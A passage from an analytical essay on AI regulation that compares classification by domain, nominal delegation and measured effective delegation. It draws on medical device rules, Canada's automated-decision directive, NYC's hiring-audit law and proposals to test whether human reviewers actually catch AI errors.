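Medical regulators have long classified software by both domain and delegation. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published a matrix for software that is itself a medical device. Its rows show how serious the patient's condition is, and its columns show how significant the software's information is to the patient's care. The matrix assigns software to categories, and Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients.

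| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software drives care if it guides the next step, for example by identifying early signs of a disease. It informs care if it only lists options or compiles background information. The columns resemble a scale of delegation, but the matrix ranks software by its intended role, so it records only nominal delegation.

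Moving one step along either axis changes the category by one, except near the lowest corner. This equal weighting would be right if a step in delegation multiplied the expected harm by about as much as a step in seriousness. In the earlier calculation with four invented systems, severity varied by a factor of 1,000 and the propagation probability by about 5.7. Divided evenly between two steps, that is a factor of about 32 per step for severity and 2.4 for delegation. With those figures, the matrix would give delegation far too much weight. But stakes vary less within medicine than across all domains, so the real imbalance could be much smaller.

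The matrix also leaves out the error rate. The autonomous retinal system diagnoses a serious condition, while the Epic Sepsis Model looks for early signs of a critical one, so both would probably belong in category III. Yet the sepsis model missed about five times as large a share of sick patients as the retinal system did. Regulators can require evidence of accuracy after classifying a product, but a hospital could not have learned of this difference from the category alone.

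US law puts more weight on whether the user can check the software's reasoning. Under a 2016 statute, software that supports a health professional's decision is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, without relying mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images or advise patients do not qualify for this exemption.

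In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of this exemption. Its 2022 guidance had excluded software that gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the exemption's other conditions. A single recommendation leaves less of the choice to the physician, so the FDA now accepts more delegation, provided the physician can examine the reasoning.

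The reviews by Romeo and Conti and by Sánchez give some support to this emphasis on verification. But wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they could have checked it against the written cases. The FDA's distinction between professionals and patients has a firmer basis, because patients can check far less.

Canada's federal government limits how much an agency may delegate to an automated system according to the stakes of the decision. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, an agency completes a questionnaire about a planned system, and the resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels. The levels reflect how strongly decisions affect people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things, and how easily those effects can be reversed. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human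 involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision.

The two accidents with coding agents showed that reversibility is a useful addition. An agency can assess it before launch by asking, for example, whether a wrongly refused applicant could later receive the missed payments.

One weakness of the scoring, though, is that safeguards such as consultation and testing can lower the impact score. An agency that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for safeguards gets a 15 per cent deduction from its impact score. For a system with 55 per cent of the maximum impact score, the deduction would bring the score below 50 per cent and move the system from level III to level II, where the agency could automate the decision completely. Safeguards may well lower the error rate, but they do not make a wrong decision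 less damaging to the person affected. Another weakness is that the agency answers the questions about its own system.

### How delegation tests work in practice

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, requires employers who use certain automated tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city has enforced it since July 2023. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace discretionary decisions, but the city agency responsible narrowed this by regulation to tools whose output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equally important factors therefore has no duties under the law.

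In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had published an audit that the students could find. The rest did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have concluded that their recruiters retain enough discretion. Employers make that judgment themselves and do not have to publish it, so an outsider can't tell a lawful exemption from a violation.

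The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The AI Act's registration duty for exempt systems should make such disputes easier to investigate, because a provider must at least record its claim to an exemption. The duty does not help if a provider decides that its system has no listed purpose, because the provider then has nothing to register.

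Even employers and agencies that comply may not prevent much harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep the power to override a system, and others require the human role to be meaningful. Green concludes from earlier experiments that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt and let agencies shift the blame to front-line staff. He proposes that agencies justify both the system and its oversight before using it.

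This conclusion has limits, because the hotline staff in Allegheny County and the advanced radiology residents had the information or training to resist some wrong advice. Green's criticism applies more strongly to a law that requires a reviewer but does not require the reviewer to have such information or training.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that a person can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as explaining a decision, treating an applicant with dignity or slowing a process down. A reviewer who catches few errors might still do some of these well. But the three authors agree that lawmakers often add a person without specifying that person's purpose. The other purposes also give no reason to expect fewer wrong decisions.

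The AI Act goes further than most of the policies Green criticized. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limitations, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. These requirements still cover only what overseers are able to do. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could meet the design requirements while the customer's staff approve nearly everything.

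### Reviewers in name only

Laws that apply only to automated decisions give firms an incentive to add a reviewer who changes nothing. Such review can take very little time. Cigna's doctors signed its batch refusals in about 100 hours, whereas spending 10 minutes on each file would have taken 50,000 hours. A company trying to avoid an AI law could save as much time by relying on signatures, though Cigna was not trying to do so.

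Nobody has established how many firms do this. The Amsterdam appeal court's judgment against Uber shows that a company can claim human involvement without being able to prove that it mattered. The low number of published audits in New York could mean that use of the exemption is widespread, but it could equally mean that employers are ignoring the law or not using the tools. An increase in reported human review would not reveal the number either, because some firms may respond to the law by hiring reviewers who do the job properly.

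The tests also differ in how hard they are to evade. A firm can avoid New York's law by giving the score, at least on paper, no more weight than other factors. To avoid California's privacy rules, it would need a reviewer who analyses the output and other relevant information, which takes time and may leave records that an investigator can examine. The European Commission does not let a provider escape the AI Act's high-risk class simply by adding a human to the process.

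When a law starts from domain, the opportunity for evasion lies in product descriptions rather than staffing. A provider of software for benefits offices might call its output "supporting information" when caseworkers treat it as a recommendation. The Commission can compare that description with the provider's instructions and marketing, but these documents show only what the provider intended. An authority would have to observe how caseworkers respond to the software to find out whether it materially influences decisions, and a law based on delegation requires the same evidence.

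## Classifications that could capture delegation

Legislators fixed the AI Act's classes before anyone could observe how people respond to the systems in them. Critics of the Act object that legislators also had little evidence of harm. When the European Commission proposed the law, it acknowledged that robust evidence was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations instead of studying systems in use. The Council and the European Parliament then proposed further high-risk uses with little or no explanation. Critics also complain that nobody assesses the risk of the particular system. Software that only finds duplicate records can fall within a listed area, and its provider must then document why it qualifies for an exemption.

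The main defence of fixed classes is legal certainty. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, explains that predetermined risk levels keep burdens proportionate, but only if the criteria are clear. A provider that places its system too low leaves risks unaddressed and faces a fine, while one that places it too high pays to meet duties it does not have. Gil Gasiola finds the Act itself unclear, partly because the Commission's pyramid of four risk levels leaves out exempted systems in listed areas, even though those systems have their own duties. The article replaces the pyramid with a series of yes-or-no questions, but none of them would show how often users will catch the model's errors.

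### Proposals based on autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose certifying an agent's autonomy before release. A certificate would state the highest level at which the agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent along with an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent will not exceed that level. An outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it later added, for example, a tool that could alter a database.

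To determine the level, testers would first have the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. An agent that reached a chosen success rate would be at level 5. Otherwise, the testers would repeat the tasks with increasing help from a user, starting with simple approvals, until the agent reached that rate. This measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much it seeks. Suppose the required rate is 80 per cent and an agent that never consults anyone completes 60 per cent of the tasks. It would get a level below 5 even though it works unattended. A certificate would also cover only nominal delegation.

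*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, sorts AI agents into five levels of autonomy to help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. An agent's level depends on how broad its tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what it can access. Users would usually be liable for agents at levels 1 to 3, and more of the liability would shift to developers at levels 4 and 5.

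British law on self-driving cars is the model for this. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. Insurers compensate victims promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Liability lets a court examine what the user could actually have done to prevent the harm, and it would give developers a reason to build better controls. But Interface warns that users who expect to escape liability may deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly. Developers might also add an approval prompt mainly to make the user liable. The British system requires the authorities to approve a vehicle before it goes on the road, but agents need no such approval. Liability also does little for people who never learn that an agent harmed them, such as a job applicant whose CV it discarded.

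*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers companies a way to classify the agents they build for themselves. Assessors score an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, the sensitivity of its data and its "blast radius" (how widely a failure could spread). A score of 3 on any dimension, or Level 5 on Feng's scale, puts the agent in the top tier, so low scores elsewhere cannot offset a serious danger.

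Assessors also calculate an average, but it never changes the tier. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score above 1, which already rules out the lowest tier. The tier therefore depends almost entirely on the highest single score, and with twelve dimensions at least one high score is likely. If each dimension independently had a 10 per cent chance of a 3, about 72 per cent of agents would be in the top tier. Liu and colleagues apply the framework to seven typical agents and place four in the top tier and none in the lowest. They place even a tool that only suggests code completions in the middle tier.

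Their examples also show how much the scores depend on the assessor. For authority to act, the scoring rules give a 1 to a system that only advises and a 3 to one with full authority to carry out transactions, yet the example agent that handles purchases and payments gets a 1. It therefore ranks below a decision-support tool that only advises but works with regulated data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that the result describes a system at one point in time. They reject the objection that the framework is too restrictive, arguing that early warnings help developers build products that last.

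In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) come closest to classifying effective delegation. They would track each system on three continuous dimensions: who makes the decisions, how independently the system runs, and who answers for the outcome. They would keep legal categories but define them by thresholds on these dimensions, much as doctors define obesity as a body mass index of 30 or more. They argue that some credit tools introduced as decision support now make the decisions in practice because reviewers increasingly defer to them. A hospital could detect a similar shift by regularly checking how often clinicians override a diagnostic system.

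Engin and Hand give no units for their dimensions, and they accept that measuring the dimensions is an unsolved problem. Body mass index, by contrast, works as a threshold because any two clinics can measure height and weight the same way.

### How to measure effective delegation

Planting errors is the most direct method. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) suggests regular "mystery shopping", in which an organization gives reviewers deliberately misleading data or outputs and checks whether they object. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

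A useful estimate of the catch rate requires a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch half of 100, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and with 25 it is about 20 points. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, or the catch rate will look too high. Someone must also intercept any that the reviewers miss before they affect a person.

It also matters which errors a test counts. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report on human oversight (EDPS, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A lender's staff might therefore catch most of the bad loans but few of the wrongful refusals. A test should include both kinds of error and report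 them separately.

Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That figure does not show whether the officers overrode the right cases. A falling override rate could mean that reviewers have stopped checking or that the model has improved.

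The time a reviewer spends on each case limits how much they can check. A reviewer cannot seriously review a case in a few seconds, but could also keep a file open for ten minutes without reviewing it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority sets no minimum review time because the time needed depends on the decision.

Reviewers also need independent information and the freedom to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and a trainer told them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An auditor who read only the formal rules would have concluded that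 the advisers had full authority.

Testing reviewers could make this worse. The Dutch authority warns that people who feel watched may become less willing to challenge an algorithm. Reporting results for a whole team instead of each employee might help. The authority also suggests mixing in randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot assume every file is suspicious.

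A high volume of decisions can make the catch rate misleading. Agencies with too many cases to review often check only a sample, after the decisions have taken effect. If staff review 5 per cent of decisions and catch 80 per cent of the errors in that sample, they catch only 4 per cent of all errors. Reversibility determines how much damage a later correction can repair. A refund a month later may restore most of what a benefit claimant lost, but it does little for a claimant who has already been evicted.

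The table shows how an organization could game each measure and who would hold the data. "Customer" means the organization that uses the system.

| Measure | How to game it | Data before release | Data after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to planted errors | Plant obvious errors or warn the reviewers | Provider, from trials with users | Customer |
| Override rate | Set a quota and let staff fill it with trivial changes | Provider, from pilots | Customer, and the provider if it hosts the system |
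| Time per case | Leave files open or delay the approval button | Provider, from pilots | Customer, in its activity logs |
| Information and authority | Grant authority on paper but penalize overrides | Customer, in procedures and training plans | Customer's personnel records and the reviewers themselves |
| Reversibility | Count a right of appeal that few people use | Provider and customer, from the design | Customer, courts and appeal bodies |
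| Volume | Divide one system among several subsidiaries | Provider and customer, as forecasts | Customer, and the provider if it hosts the system |

Most evidence about effective delegation appears only after release, and the customer holds most of it. Because the customer has an interest in showing that its reviewers work well, an outside auditor would need access to the raw logs and would have to choose which errors to plant to test the reviewers.

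When people use a chatbot at home, there is no customer organization to collect any of this. The provider has the conversations but seldom knows what the user did next, and it cannot plant dangerous medical advice in real conversations. It would have to rely on simulated cases and follow-up surveys.

### Seven systems under three schemes

The next table compares three ways of deciding which systems should be subject to strict duties. The domain column follows the AI Act, including its separate route for regulated products such as medical devices. The nominal column records whether a system is designed to advise, act with approval or act alone. Under a simple nominal rule, strict duties would apply only to systems designed to act alone.

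A combined scheme could multiply three quantities:

score = stakes × share of errors nobody catches × share of harm nobody can undo

Stakes run from 0 to 100 and represent the harm from an error that nobody corrects. The second factor measures effective delegation, and the third reversibility. The score is the average lasting harm from one of the model's errors, and a score of 15 or more brings strict duties. All the numbers, including the threshold, are illustrative.

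| System | Domain list | Nominal level | Stakes | Errors nobody catches | Harm nobody can undo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader of scans | High-risk | Advises | 80 | 20% | 90% | 14.4 |
| Triage that removes a reader | High-risk | Acts alone | 80 | 50% | 90% | 36.0 |
| Credit score | High-risk | Advises | 40 | 50% | 50% | 10.0 |
| CV sorter | High-risk | Advises | 40 | 90% | 50% | 18.0 |
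| Public medical chatbot | Usually not high-risk | Advises | 50 | 80% | 80% | 32.0 |
| Coding agent with access to live data | Not high-risk | Acts with approval | 40 | 90% | 80% | 28.8 |
| Spam filter | Not high-risk | Acts alone | 2 | 90% | 50% | 0.9 |

The domain list leaves out the chatbot and the coding agent. It arguably should not include the second reader, because in this example a radiologist examines each scan independently and catches most of the software's errors.

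The nominal rule does worse. It places strict duties on the spam filter, which acts alone but rarely does more than hide an e-mail. It misses the CV sorter, which formally only advises, even though a recruiter who reads only the top of the list never sees good candidates ranked near the bottom. It also misses the coding agent, which asks for approval by default but whose user has turned the prompts off. Extending strict duties to every system that acts with approval would cover the agent but still miss the CV sorter and the chatbot.

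The combined scheme selects the triage system, the CV sorter, the chatbot and the coding agent. This result depends on invented numbers, so it doesn't prove that the scheme would work. The scheme could also go wrong by overestimating how many errors people catch. The credit score is exempt from strict duties because loan officers catch half of its errors. If those errors came from a bias that no single file reveals, the officers might catch none of them, which would raise the credit score's result from 10 to 20.

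The triage system gets the highest score even though radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with similar software. The formula leaves out how often the model errs and how patients would fare without it. Strict duties might still be reasonable for this system if they required the provider to supply the kind of evidence that MASAI produced.

Reversibility makes the largest difference for the coding agent. A tested backup that reduced the irreparable share of the harm from 80 to 10 per cent would lower the agent's score from 28.8 to 3.6. The developer would get no credit for this under either of the other schemes. But a backup cannot undo a leak of customers' data, so an assessor would have to consider each type of damage separately.

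### Cost, change and rights

Measuring catch rates would be slow for small organizations. If planted errors make up 3 per cent of cases, collecting 100 of them takes about 3,300 cases. The lender with 1,000 applications a month would finish in just over three months, but a clinic with 100 cases a month would need almost three years. Several clinics could pool their results, although this would hide differences between them.

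Two rules could reduce the cost. A regulator could skip any system with stakes below 15, because it could not reach the threshold even if nobody caught its errors or could undo the harm. For the others, the regulator could assume that nobody catches any errors until the organization shows otherwise. The credit-scoring system would then start at 20, and a lender that wanted lighter duties would have to pay for the test. But the lender would have a strong incentive to choose test errors that are easy to catch.

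A system's class could also change after release. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital triage system that passes its assessment. A respiratory outbreak then changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, and the hospital's engineers also make changes. The provider insists that it is still the same system, but many clinicians consider it a different one.

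The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. If clinicians stopped checking the output, nobody would have modified the system, so a large increase in effective delegation might not lead to a new assessment. The Act does require providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, partly with data from customers, and regulators could use this monitoring to collect catch rates.

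Ferrario's provider has licensed the system to twelve hospitals, and each could easily have a different catch rate. A single class for the product would then be wrong for some of them. A regulator could instead base the provider's duties on what the provider knows at the time of sale, such as the system's purpose and error rate, and base each hospital's duties on how its staff use the system.

Frequent reclassification would bring back the uncertainty that fixed lists avoid. In the table, the second reader scores 14.4 because radiologists miss 20 per cent of its errors. If the margin of error on that percentage were 10 points, the true score could be from 7.2 to 21.6, so chance alone could move the product from one class to the other. Engin and Hand compare categories that change too easily to a statistical model that is too sensitive to noise. One remedy is to reclassify only on fixed dates,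 and only when the whole range of possible scores lies on one side of the threshold.

The objection about rights is harder to answer. Multiplying the factors lets careful review offset high stakes, so the combined scheme would exempt a credit score that the AI Act covers. Critics of risk-based regulation argue that fundamental rights cannot be treated as a matter of degree, because an act either violates a right or does not. An applicant refused a loan because of their ethnicity has suffered discrimination even if the bank's officers catch most such errors.

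Some corrections also come too late. EDPS gives the example of a system that identifies people for arrest and search. If police officers check the match after the arrest and release the person, a simple catch rate still counts the error as caught. Since the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment did not favour the fairer system, a low degree of delegation also does not always prevent discrimination.

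Regulators could protect rights by keeping the domain list as a minimum. Duties such as testing for discrimination and explaining decisions would apply to every listed use, whatever the catch rate, and measuring delegation could only add to them. Engin and Hand suggest a similar arrangement, in which the AI Act's tiers set baseline requirements and continuous measurement adjusts oversight within each tier. But providers of well-supervised credit scores and second readers would get no relief from those duties. Measuring delegation would help only by adding safeguards where reviewers catch little and by covering systems that the list leaves out, such as the chatbot and the coding agent.
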